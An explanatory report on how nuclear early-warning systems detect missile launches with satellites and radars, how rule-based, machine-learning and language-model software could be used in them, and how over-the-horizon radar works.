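# Artificial intelligence in nuclear early warning, intelligence analysis and over-the-horizon radar

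## How nuclear early warning works, and which kinds of AI it could use

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile or bomber attack while it is under way and reporting it to the leaders who would have to respond. The main sensors are infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and large ground radars, which pick up the missile later in its flight. The systems also include processing sites, warning centres and their staff. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, and China is now building its own. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and control nuclear forces. Intelligence agencies also contribute to early warning by watching for signs that an adversary is preparing to attack.

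Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s, but interest in using AI that learns from data is newer. All nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in advanced AI for their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), though they keep most of their plans for nuclear systems secret. Most of the public detail about how warning works concerns the United States, so outsiders can follow only the American system step by step.

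### From launch to leader

Strategic warning is notice, before any launch, that an attack may be coming. It comes mostly from intelligence, such as signs that mobile missiles are leaving their garrisons or that nuclear-capable aircraft are moving to forward positions. Tactical warning is notice from sensors that a launch has happened.

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, set out its missile-warning procedures in a 2011 instruction called SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under freedom-of-information law. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes 2026), by the institute's director, examines it closely and acknowledges that newer rules may have replaced it. ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation.) The instruction defines strategic warning as notice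 that hostilities "may be imminent", arriving minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand and probably from intelligence sources. Herb Lin, one of Hayes's reviewers, objected that "imminent" could cover both sensor warning and intelligence warning, which work on very different timescales. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner 2025) blurs the terms further by classing radars and satellites as "strategic warning". It is more useful to separate the two kinds of warning by whether a missile has been launched yet.

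Strategic Command divides the sensors' work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from background aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and direction whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres by data link or voice.

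A satellite detects a hot plume and sends the data to the ground. The main processing site for American warning satellites is at Buckley, in Colorado, where crews turn the data into event reports. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift, while wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran can produce hundreds in a day. The reports go to warning centres, including those of Strategic Command and of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that monitors the air and space approaches to North America. NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under attack. If a threat looks real, officers convene a conference by secure voice or video link, and more senior people join in stages, up to the president.

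Intelligence is also part of this chain, because the analysts who first look at a sensor report weigh it against the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study required by Congress. An apparent mass launch looks like a fault on a calm day but much more like an attack during a war between nuclear powers, so this safeguard is weakest when the danger of a mistake is greatest. The study also found that strategic warning had decayed. During the Cold War, watch cells across the US government tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, but that practice has faded.

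A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. The table shows how those minutes would go, based on *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of rapid launch.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume and pass the data to warning teams |
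| 4 | The teams must state their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile attack: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
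| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon's war room transmits it, and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite data and their first judgement. Blair estimates that the president then has about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates that the president would have under ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) allows two or three minutes at best for weighing the options. These are outsiders' reconstructions, and they differ partly over how much of the half hour is spent confirming that the attack is real.

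Submarines can shorten a missile's flight considerably. Blair's figures for American submarine missiles imply a flight of roughly 15 to 20 minutes, and a missile fired from close to its target would need less. In *On the Precipice* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Peter L. Hays (not Peter Hayes of Nautilus) gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. Coastal radars would detect a nearby submarine's missile sooner than the northern radars detect one coming over the pole, so Blair's schedule would not apply exactly. But on that schedule, a missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the president had finished deliberating. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

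### Two kinds of physics and one deadline

American procedure requires two independent sources, working on different physical principles, to confirm an attack before officers treat it as a viable threat. This rule is called dual phenomenology, and the two sources are usually infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can fool an infrared detector but returns no radar echo, and a fault in a radar's computer gives a satellite no heat to detect. For a false alarm to pass as an attack, both systems would have to err at the same time and in matching ways.

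That protection holds only in areas that both sensors cover. Strategic Command rates infrared and radar coverage by colour, and a system is green when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come. A green system can therefore miss up to a quarter of that area. Hays notes that the United States is more exposed to missiles from the south because it has closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia.

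Dual phenomenology also depends on the two sources staying independent until someone compares them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese interest in fusing data from different types of sensor, along with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It concludes that this combination could undermine dual phenomenology. If one program interprets both feeds and produces a single assessment, a flaw in the program affects the interpretation of both.

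Confirmation takes time, and how much is available depends on policy. A launch-on-warning posture allows retaliation after an attack is detected but before the warheads land. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, noted that sensors able to see a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them, and the early radars then provided about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. The option entered the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan (National Security Archive, 2019). China seems to be moving towards the same posture. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, China's warning satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. The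 Pentagon calls the posture these satellites would support "early warning counterstrike".

Launching on warning matters to dual phenomenology because it removes the last and most reliable check, which is waiting to see whether anything explodes. If both sensors are wrong, a country that plans to absorb the first strike before replying will discover the error within half an hour, but a country that launches on warning will already have fired missiles it can't recall. The posture also leaves little time for the second sensor to confirm the attack. In Blair's table, the president learns of the attack from satellite data alone, and the radars report between the tenth and fifteenth minute, two to seven minutes before the order has to go out. If a radar is damaged, or its report is late or ambiguous, the president has to choose between acting on one sensor and risking the land-based missiles.

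Analysts disagree about how likely such a mistake is. Critics, whose case the Congressional Research Service (2018) summarises, note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues reply that people identified every one of those false warnings before a president had to make a decision. They add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that with submarines safe at sea a president would rarely have reason to hurry. They consider a massive launch when there is no attack extremely unlikely, and they recommend keeping the option to launch on warning because it discourages an enemy from trying a disarming strike.

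The reply is a good one for American submarines but weaker as a general reassurance. A clean record over a few serious false warnings cannot establish that the failure rate is very low, and a state with a smaller or more exposed force than America's would feel more pressure to fire early. Even on the more optimistic view, a wrong warning does more harm where a leader can act on it at once.

### False alarms and missed attacks

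A false alarm is a report of an attack or target that does not exist, and a missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to report. Strategic Command calls the corresponding operator errors in its regional warning system "false reports" and "mission failures". A false report is a released report of a missile event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A mission failure is a missile event that met the criteria but for which no operator released a report.

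The two errors are linked. A detector, human or machine, in effect gives each event a score for how much it resembles a launch, and reports the event if the score reaches some threshold *t*. That gives two rates:

- false-alarm rate = P(score ≥ *t*, given no launch)
- miss rate = P(score < *t*, given a launch)

Raising *t* lowers the first and raises the second. Take some invented numbers. Harmless flashes score 0 on average and real launches score 3, and both scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the detector reports about 159 of every 1,000 harmless flashes and misses about 2 of every 100 launches. At 2 it reports 23 flashes and misses 16 launches. At 3 it reports only one flash in the thousand, and misses half the launches. (An attack with two hundred missiles gives the detector two hundred chances, so a strict threshold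 mainly endangers warning of a small attack.)

Only a better detector can reduce false alarms and missed launches at the same time. If new software or a sharper sensor raises the average score of real launches from 3 to 5 and leaves the scores of flashes unchanged, a threshold of 3 still raises a false alarm for one flash in a thousand, but it misses about 2 launches in 100 instead of 50. Raising the threshold on the old system would also produce fewer false alarms, so a claim that an AI system reduces them is meaningful only if it includes the miss rate.

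Strategic Command acknowledges this trade-off in its instruction, which gives each warning role an "anomalous report rate" that operators can adjust but that "can never be eliminated". Yet the same instruction repeatedly requires warning for national leaders to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. Hayes calls the insistence on unambiguous information "likely often misleading if not delusional". That criticism is harsh but hard to answer, because no threshold can make warnings both always fast and never unclear.

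The setting also depends on who receives the warning. Missiles fired within a region, at a US base in the Gulf for instance, arrive so soon that commanders there follow a doctrine of "assured warning". It accepts more false reports in return for quicker ones, because a false report usually just makes troops take shelter unnecessarily. Warning of an attack on the American homeland goes to someone who might respond with nuclear weapons, so the instruction leaves little room for error. But the same satellites and control station provide both kinds of warning, and Hayes worries that an error made under the looser regional standard could also reach those who decide on a nuclear response.

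People also change the threshold. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, to guard against accidental release. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

Chambers and colleagues describe the same two errors at the president's level and treat both as miscalculation. A president might order a nuclear strike on a false or misread warning, or the system might leave a president too unsure to act in time to prevent further nuclear strikes on the country. Most public argument about AI in early warning concerns the first error, but the second is a big part of why the military wants AI.

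### Three kinds of software

"AI in early warning" can refer to three kinds of program that have little in common in how they work or how they fail.

Rule-based systems follow instructions written by their developers, such as to report a launch if an infrared signal exceeds a set brightness for a set time and moves in a certain way. They have been part of nuclear warning almost from the start. Hays traces them from SAGE, the 1950s air-defence network that used large computers to track bombers by radar, to the signal processing that cleaned up returns in the first missile-warning radars. The satellites of the 1970s then matched infrared signatures automatically to separate missile plumes from the background. SIPRI counts all such software as AI, and describes present-day warning systems as relying on it to identify a launch, work out the trajectory and send the result to human operators for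 validation. Engineers can trace any output back to a rule, but developers have to foresee each situation and rewrite the rules when a new kind of missile or source of glare appears.

A machine-learning program gets its rules from examples instead of having a person write them. Developers give the program many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. For early warning, such a program could separate missile plumes from other infrared events or, in an example from Hays, tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for distinguishing missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Machine learning can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but its performance depends on its examples, and nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. The training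 data have to come from test flights, space launches, conventional wars and simulations, and the program may behave oddly if a real attack looks different.

A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers questions and writes prose. It has no obvious use in spotting a plume within a minute of launch, but it could help with strategic warning, which already relies largely on written material. For example, an analyst could have it read a week of reports on an adversary's missile forces and draft a summary of what has changed. A plume classifier's errors are typically wrong labels or scores, which engineers can count by testing it against known launches. An LLM can write a fluent summary that leaves out the one report that mattered or states a source's guess as fact, and changing a threshold setting does not fix such errors.

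The rule-based program and the plume classifier give results within seconds to an operator at a screen. The language model's summary might circulate for days before a crisis and influence how everyone interprets the next alarm, including the analysts who check sensor data against the international situation.

Officials seldom make clear which kind of AI they mean. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. That description could apply to a plume classifier, a language model that drafts briefings, or much of the software already in service. Saltini and colleagues judge it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3. They cite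 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency test language models. These agreements are poor evidence about the software that interprets data from early-warning satellites, which belongs to other organisations and does a different job.

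## Detecting missile launches from satellites and radars

Detection and discrimination, the first two tasks in Strategic Command's procedure, each consist of smaller computing steps, and machine learning could help with some of these much more than others. The exhaust of an intercontinental missile is so bright that simple software can detect it from 36,000 km up. It is harder to rule out the many other things that resemble missiles, and to track targets that are dim, close together or manoeuvring.

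### From infrared frames to a missile report

A warning satellite carries a grid of infrared detectors that produces a stream of images, or frames. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the newest American system will process them. Software will pick out possible targets in the raw frames and link these detections into two-dimensional tracks, which record an object's position, brightness and motion across the field of view. Ground software will then combine tracks from satellites viewing the object from different angles into a three-dimensional track. The system must do all of this in near real time.

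Before anything else the software has to remove the background. Most of the heat in a frame comes from land, sea and sunlit cloud, while a distant missile fills a few pixels and has no visible shape. The simplest programs subtract the previous frame, so that whatever stayed the same cancels out, or compare each pixel with its neighbours. A more elaborate method arranges a sequence of frames as one table of numbers, *D*, and splits it into three parts:

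*D* = *B* + *T* + *N*

*B* is the background, *T* the targets and *N* the noise. Successive backgrounds look nearly alike, so *B* should be highly repetitive ("low-rank"). Targets cover few pixels, so *T* should be almost all zeros ("sparse"). The software searches for the split that best satisfies both conditions and needs no training examples.

Deep learning, which fits many-layered networks to labelled frames, now dominates the research. Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, surveyed more than 1,000 papers and listed 558 on deep learning, against 159 on low-rank methods. They think the networks cope with a wider range of difficulties, but that most still need work before they can run in real time. They found no algorithm of any kind that handles all the main difficulties at once. At least 70 percent of the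 publications come from laboratories in China, and the most prolific author works at the country's National University of Defense Technology. This is evidence of Chinese expertise, but it does not show which algorithms China's warning centres use.

After removing the background, the software compares what remains with a threshold. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gives an example for a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, which stays above one region of the Earth. The threshold is about 4.75 times the noise level, which bell-curve noise exceeds one time in a million. An intercontinental missile's plume gives a signal 780,000 times the noise, so detection is practically certain. The airframe of an SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, gives a signal 7.8 times the noise, and the sensor would detect it 99.9 percent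 of the time. A civilian jet's signal is weaker than the noise, so the sensor would almost never detect it.

This calculation leaves out clutter, and a sunlit cloud edge can be far brighter than sensor noise. Even so, it suggests that machine learning would help little in detecting a large missile in clear view. It could help more with faint targets, which software can bring out by adding frames. Adding *n* frames along the target's path multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √*n*, so nine frames raise a ratio of 2 to 6, but the software has to guess the path correctly. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) tests a learned multi-frame detector on targets with a signal-to-noise ratio below 3.

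A sensor with a million pixels and a false-alarm rate of one in a million per pixel would produce about one false detection per frame. Track formation removes nearly all of these. The software predicts where an object should appear next and checks for a detection there. Suppose it searches 25 pixels around the predicted spot and requires detections in three consecutive frames. After a first false detection, the chance that noise produces both later detections is (25 × 10⁻⁶)², or about 6 in 10 billion. At one frame a second, noise would create a false track roughly once in fifty years.

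Operational systems produce false tracks every day, so most of these must come from things that persist between frames, such as drifting cloud edges, fires and aircraft. Raising the brightness threshold removes few of them because many are bright. A learned classifier is more useful at this step than at earlier ones because it can weigh dozens of features of a track together, and a programmer would struggle to write a rule that does the same.

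Conventional software identifies a missile's type by comparing its track with stored profiles. A rocket's brightness changes as one stage burns out and the next ignites, and the timing of these changes and the rocket's acceleration differ between types. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests that AI could match a suspected launch's infrared signature against those of known missiles. A learned model might do this from a partial record, for example when cloud hides the first part of the burn. But an ordinary classifier will label a new type of missile as one of the types it was trained on.

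Objects flying close together can merge into one blob in an image. The usual way to separate them is to search for the smallest set of points that would reproduce the blob once the optics had blurred them. Bouwmans and colleagues report recent deep networks that do the same job. They have to recover the number of objects, as well as each object's brightness and its position to within a fraction of a pixel. The number matters a good deal for warning, because a launch of twenty missiles is probably not a test, whereas a single missile could be.

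The last step is to estimate where the missile came from and where it is going. A single satellite measures only direction, so the software has to combine its track with a second satellite's or assume a standard flight profile. The launch point is fairly easy to estimate, but the impact point is much harder because a small error in the estimated speed becomes a large error in position over the flight. A missile with a range of 10,000 km reaches about 7.2 km per second, and by ballistic geometry an error of one metre per second moves the predicted impact by about 6 km. An error of 50 metres per second moves it by 300 km, more than enough to confuse a missile field with a city. Better software can narrow the error, but a learned model cannot supply information that the sensor never measured. Ground radars track the missile after its engines stop and measure its path more directly.

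Machine learning could also monitor the sensors for faults, which operators already do with built-in tests and lists of dead pixels. Agahi suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction, and notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. But a real attack would also produce unusual readings, so a fault detector that relies only on how unusual a reading is could cast doubt on a true warning.

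### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The best-documented American attempt to use machine learning in missile-launch detection is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman designed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation of warning satellites. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force article, reports that the idea won $3 million in an internal competition and had a total budget of $5.4 million. Space Force personnel were then tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

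Those figures imply only five or six real events a month. Hayes's figure of six to twenty missiles on a quiet shift is far higher, so the two must be counts of different things, and the 1,200-to-1 ratio is best treated as a rough guide to the workload.

The software classifies each track as real or false using dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives a figure of 70 percent. At the reported ratio, an 80 percent cut would leave 240 false tracks for each real one, and a 70 percent cut would leave 360. Either cut would save operators a lot of work, but nearly all the tracks they see would still be false.

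The claim about real events matters more than the 80 percent figure, but it is hard to assess because the Space Force has not published how many real tracks the trial included. If the sample had the same mix as the operational stream, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real ones. A filter that discarded 3.5 percent of real tracks on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of keeping all 83. The developers may well have used many more real tracks from the archive, which would make the result stronger. Either way, the trial provides little evidence about how the filter would handle missiles unlike those in the archive.

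It is also unclear what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events "presented to operators", but John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNet, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the system would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. An operator can catch a real missile that the software has misjudged only if the track stays on the screen.

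The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by the end of March 2025. There is no known public announcement that it did so, and no known result from live use. In November 2026, Agahi still described the project only as it stood in 2024, when Northrop was developing it. The software may have entered service without an announcement, or the Space Force's newer ground system may have superseded it.

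### New satellites and new ground software

The United States is replacing a few large satellites in distant orbits with a mix that includes hundreds of small ones in low orbits. The table draws on GAO's January 2026 audit and Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

| System | Orbit | Number of satellites | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 in total | Last two retired in September 2026 |
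| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, counting sensors on other satellites | In service |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 planned | First launch planned for 2026 |
| Medium-orbit warning satellites | Medium Earth orbit | 24–36 planned | First launch planned for 2026 |
| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture | Low Earth orbit | 616 planned in the first three operational batches, for tracking and communications | First operational launches in 2025 |

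When the last of the 1970s-era satellites retired, the Space Force was still preparing to field their successors. The launch of the first Next-Generation satellite had already slipped to 2026 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*).

Low orbits bring sensors much closer to faint targets. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a satellite thirty times nearer receives a signal 900 times as strong. The Pentagon wants sensors in low orbit mainly to track hypersonic weapons. A hypersonic glider's booster burns out early in the flight, leaving only the fainter glow of the glider as the air heats it. The glider can also turn, which makes a tracker fail if it assumes a ballistic path. Conventional trackers therefore run several models of motion at once and give most weight to the one that fits best. A tracker trained on past flights could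 instead learn the manoeuvres seen in them, though it might do badly against a glider that flies differently.

Removing the background from images is harder in low orbit. A satellite there sees any one area for only about ten minutes, and the ground moves quickly beneath it, so successive frames do not line up. GAO lists separating targets from clutter as one of the main challenges. The new satellites will form two-dimensional tracks on board and send those to the ground. GAO does not say whether this software uses machine learning. If it does, the model will sort events before any person or ground computer can examine them, and a missile it fails to detect may leave no track for anyone to review.

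Progress has been slower than planned. The Space Development Agency, which is building the low-orbit system, intended its first demonstration satellites to find and track advanced threats such as hypersonic weapons without being told where to look, then pass the tracks through a network of communications satellites. It later replaced that test with a series of smaller ones. An agency official told GAO that the satellites had tracked a short-range ballistic missile through its flight and sent raw data to the ground, which was useful but easier than the original test. Raytheon asked to withdraw from a contract for seven tracking satellites after underestimating the software work, including the code a satellite needs when it loses contact with the ground. In July 2026 the agency awarded L3Harris and Sierra Space about $1.75 billion for more warning and tracking satellites, according to Stassis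 (2026), in *Space Force agency awards tech companies $1.75 billion contract*.

The matching ground software, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is meant to process data from both SBIRS and the newer satellites. Breaking Defense's *Firefly to buy SciTec with eye on Golden Dome* (2025) calls FORGE "troubled". On 23 September 2025, the squadron at Buckley that works with the infrared satellites accepted FORGE's data-processing software into missile-warning operations.

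This delivery is the strongest public sign that machine learning is now used in American launch detection. SciTec (2025), the software's developer, announced that it included "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every layer of the software. The company claimed a dramatic increase in sensitivity that allows the system to detect "more and stealthier threats sooner", but gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or description of the models. SciTec was being sold at the time, so it had reason to advertise. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, and Space Operations Command, which runs it, promised better accuracy and speed in their announcements but did not mention AI. Machine learning is probably used somewhere in FORGE, but outsiders cannot tell whether it cleans up images, rejects tracks or identifies missiles. If the system is more sensitive, it should also pick up more harmless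 events. Stengel made the same point about sensors in general, which produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive.

### From radar echo to classified track

Warning radars detect objects in their line of sight. Each sends out a radio pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. An echo that takes 20 milliseconds comes from an object 3,000 km away. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves one-sixteenth of the strength.

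As with infrared, the software has to set a threshold, but noise and clutter vary with direction and distance. A standard method estimates the local noise from *N* neighbouring cells, each covering a small span of distance, and multiplies the average by

α = *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1)

where *P* is the false-alarm rate the engineers want. With 16 neighbouring cells and a rate of one in a million, α is about 22, so an echo must be 22 times as strong as its surroundings. The formula assumes that noise follows a particular statistical pattern. Clutter with occasional strong spikes, from meteor trails or the aurora for example, breaks that assumption and produces more false alarms than the design allows. A learned detector could fit the clutter that a given radar actually receives, but it would need examples from that site and might need retraining as conditions changed.

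The software next joins detections into a track and fits a path to it. A learned model can add little to this calculation, because gravity determines the path of an object coasting above the atmosphere. If the path meets the Earth's surface, the object is coming down; otherwise it is in orbit. Operators can also check the object against a catalogue of known satellites and debris.

There is more room for AI in classifying the objects a radar detects. Speed and altitude separate missiles from aircraft and satellites. The strength of an object's echo, and how it varies as the object spins or tumbles, give some indication of size and shape. Engineers can write classification rules or train a model on recorded echoes to distinguish a warhead from a spent rocket stage. Decoys are harder to identify because their designers try to imitate a warhead's echo, and the defender may have no recordings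 of the real decoys to train on.

Software cannot make a line-of-sight radar detect objects below the horizon. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in air, a missile at an altitude of 1,000 km comes over the horizon at a distance of about 3,700 km, while a glider at 50 km does so at about 800 km. At 3 km per second, the glider would cover that distance in under five minutes. Radar that bounces signals off the ionosphere can detect targets farther away, but it has its own difficulties.

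The Space Force is modernising its radars too. In August 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026), which now owns SciTec, announced a $94 million contract to create a common design for converting ground radars to digital technology. The announcement does not describe any machine learning in the radars, though digital equipment would make it easier to add. SciTec is now designing the radar upgrade as well as writing processing software for the infrared satellites. Sharing algorithms between the two systems would weaken dual phenomenology, but there is no public evidence that they will do so.

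### Training on attacks that have never happened

Every learned component has to be trained without data from a real nuclear attack, because none has been recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists shortcomings in training data among the technical problems that could raise nuclear risk. The American infrared archive goes back decades and includes Iraq's missile launches in 1991, but it holds mostly single missiles and conventional salvos. A real attack could involve hundreds of launches from silos and submarines, along with decoys, jamming and strikes on the sensors themselves.

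Researchers have to rely on simulated data, especially public researchers, who have little access to military archives. Bouwmans and colleagues name the lack of a single large, realistic dataset as one reason for the field's limited progress. One widely used benchmark, described in *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026), has 91,022 images that combine real satellite pictures with simulated satellite motion. Such images are useful for comparing algorithms, but they can only show behaviour that their creators thought to simulate.

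Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, retrained 14 learned detectors and tested them on image collections they had not trained on. Most did much worse on these. DNANet, one of the best, trained on part of a real-image collection and detected 91 percent of targets in other images from it. On a synthetic collection, it detected 85 percent, and the area it wrongly marked as targets rose from about 14 pixels per million to 121. When trained on the synthetic images instead, it detected 99 percent of targets there but only 86 percent of those in the real images, under a slightly more lenient rule for counting a hit. On a third collection, however, the network trained on real images did better than on the collection it had trained on.

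A detector's score on familiar data can hide a large rise in false alarms on other data, but this does not show that older software is safer. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested conventional and learned detectors on a collection of real images. A conventional local-contrast method detected 79 percent of the targets and wrongly marked 136 pixels per million. DNANet, a learned detector trained only on synthetic images, detected 80 percent and wrongly marked 58 pixels per million. The learned detector still performed better on unfamiliar images, but by less than its results on familiar ones would suggest. These are benchmark images of small targets, not missile-warning data, so the size of the drop in performance would not carry over to missile warning.

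An example from radio astronomy shows that errors on new data can be strange as well as frequent. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examines a network built to detect artificial signals from space. When researchers inserted 15,000 test signals into its data, the network missed signals with unfamiliar shapes. It also missed more signals as they became brighter, even signals of the kind it had trained on, though engineers would normally expect stronger signals to be easier to detect. A missile-warning network may not share this fault, but ruling it out would require testing.

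A track filter may wrongly reject a new missile that burns briefly and flies unusually low. The filter has to produce a score even if nothing in its training archive has that combination of speed, altitude and brightness. If the nearest examples are false tracks from aircraft, it may reject the missile with high confidence, because the score measures resemblance to past examples, not how unfamiliar the object is. The filter could also mistake a new type of space rocket or an unusual industrial fire for a missile, if missiles are the closest match in the archive.

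Errors caused by an unfamiliar type of missile tend to occur together. A detector that independently misses each missile half the time would miss all ten in a small salvo only about once in a thousand attacks. But if all ten are of the same unfamiliar type and the model misreads that type, it can miss the whole salvo at once. Having many missiles to detect therefore helps less against this fault than against random noise.

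The most direct remedy is to retrain. Stengel said that when countries change their weapons, Northrop would have to add the new ones to the training scenarios. This works for missiles that an adversary has tested in view of American sensors, but less well for weapons or tactics it holds back for a war, because the first example of those would be the attack itself.

Researchers have also tried to make models less dependent on their training images. Domain adaptation adjusts a model using unlabelled data from the setting where it will work. Fu and colleagues object that someone has to collect those data beforehand, which is impossible for a nuclear war. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) synthesises images that resemble the new setting, but this still requires knowing what that setting looks like. Domain generalisation uses no data from the new setting and aims to learn features that hold everywhere. Fu's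 team found that their image collections differed mainly in phase, the part of an image's frequency pattern that records where features line up. They built a network to correct for this, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) reports gains from teaching a network to describe a scene in words before it searches for targets. But both networks were tested on existing image collections, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in an attack that no one has seen.

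Designers can limit the damage more simply by keeping a conventional detector running alongside the learned one and preventing any model from deleting a track that the conventional software classifies as dangerous. Many false tracks then stay on the screen. A program that flags unfamiliar events for human review also produces many false alarms, because harmless oddities are far more common than new missiles, and someone has to choose how odd an event must be before it interrupts an operator.

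Evaluators could also copy what Pang and colleagues did with image collections by removing every example of one missile family from the training data, retraining the filter, and counting how many of those missiles it rejects. Repeating this for each family would give at least a rough idea of how often the filter rejects missiles absent from its training data. The Space Force does not mention such a test in its public account of the Northrop trial.

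## How over-the-horizon radar works and what it contributes to nuclear warning

Over-the-horizon radar (OTHR) detects objects beyond the Earth's curve by bouncing radio signals off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. It can detect an aircraft 2,000 km away flying just above the sea, which an ordinary ground radar would miss until the last few minutes. But it gives only a rough position, and its performance depends on the time of day, the season and solar activity. During the Cold War the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to use it to detect missile launches, mostly with poor results. It now contributes to nuclear warning mainly by giving early notice of bombers, cruise missiles and ships, some of which can carry nuclear weapons.

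### The path through the ionosphere

An OTHR transmits at roughly 3 to 30 MHz, the high-frequency (HF) band that shortwave broadcasters also use. The signal travels up to the ionosphere, which starts at an altitude of about 80 km, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Sunlight there knocks electrons loose from atoms, and the free electrons bend the signal back towards the ground. The signal comes down over a wide area of land or sea, where everything it hits scatters some of it, and a very small part returns to the receiver by the same route. *OTHR multitarget tracking with a GMRF model of ionospheric parameters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the typical range as 800 to 3,000 km.

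The electrons form layers. The E layer lies at about 100 km, and the F layer, which carries most long-distance signals, at about 200 to 400 km. Each has a critical frequency *f*c, the highest frequency that it will return when a signal goes straight up. A signal that arrives at a slant needs less bending, so the layer can return a higher frequency. The secant law gives the limit:

*f*max = *f*c sec φ

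where φ is the angle between the signal and the vertical when it meets the layer. Suppose the Earth is flat, the layer acts like a mirror 300 km up, and the target is 1,500 km away. The signal rises 300 km while travelling 750 km outwards, so sec φ is about 2.7. With a critical frequency of 6 MHz, a plausible daytime value, the radar can use frequencies up to about 16 MHz. At night, when sunlight is no longer freeing electrons, the critical frequency might fall to 3 MHz and the limit to about 8 MHz. A radar still transmitting at 15 MHz would then send its signal into space.

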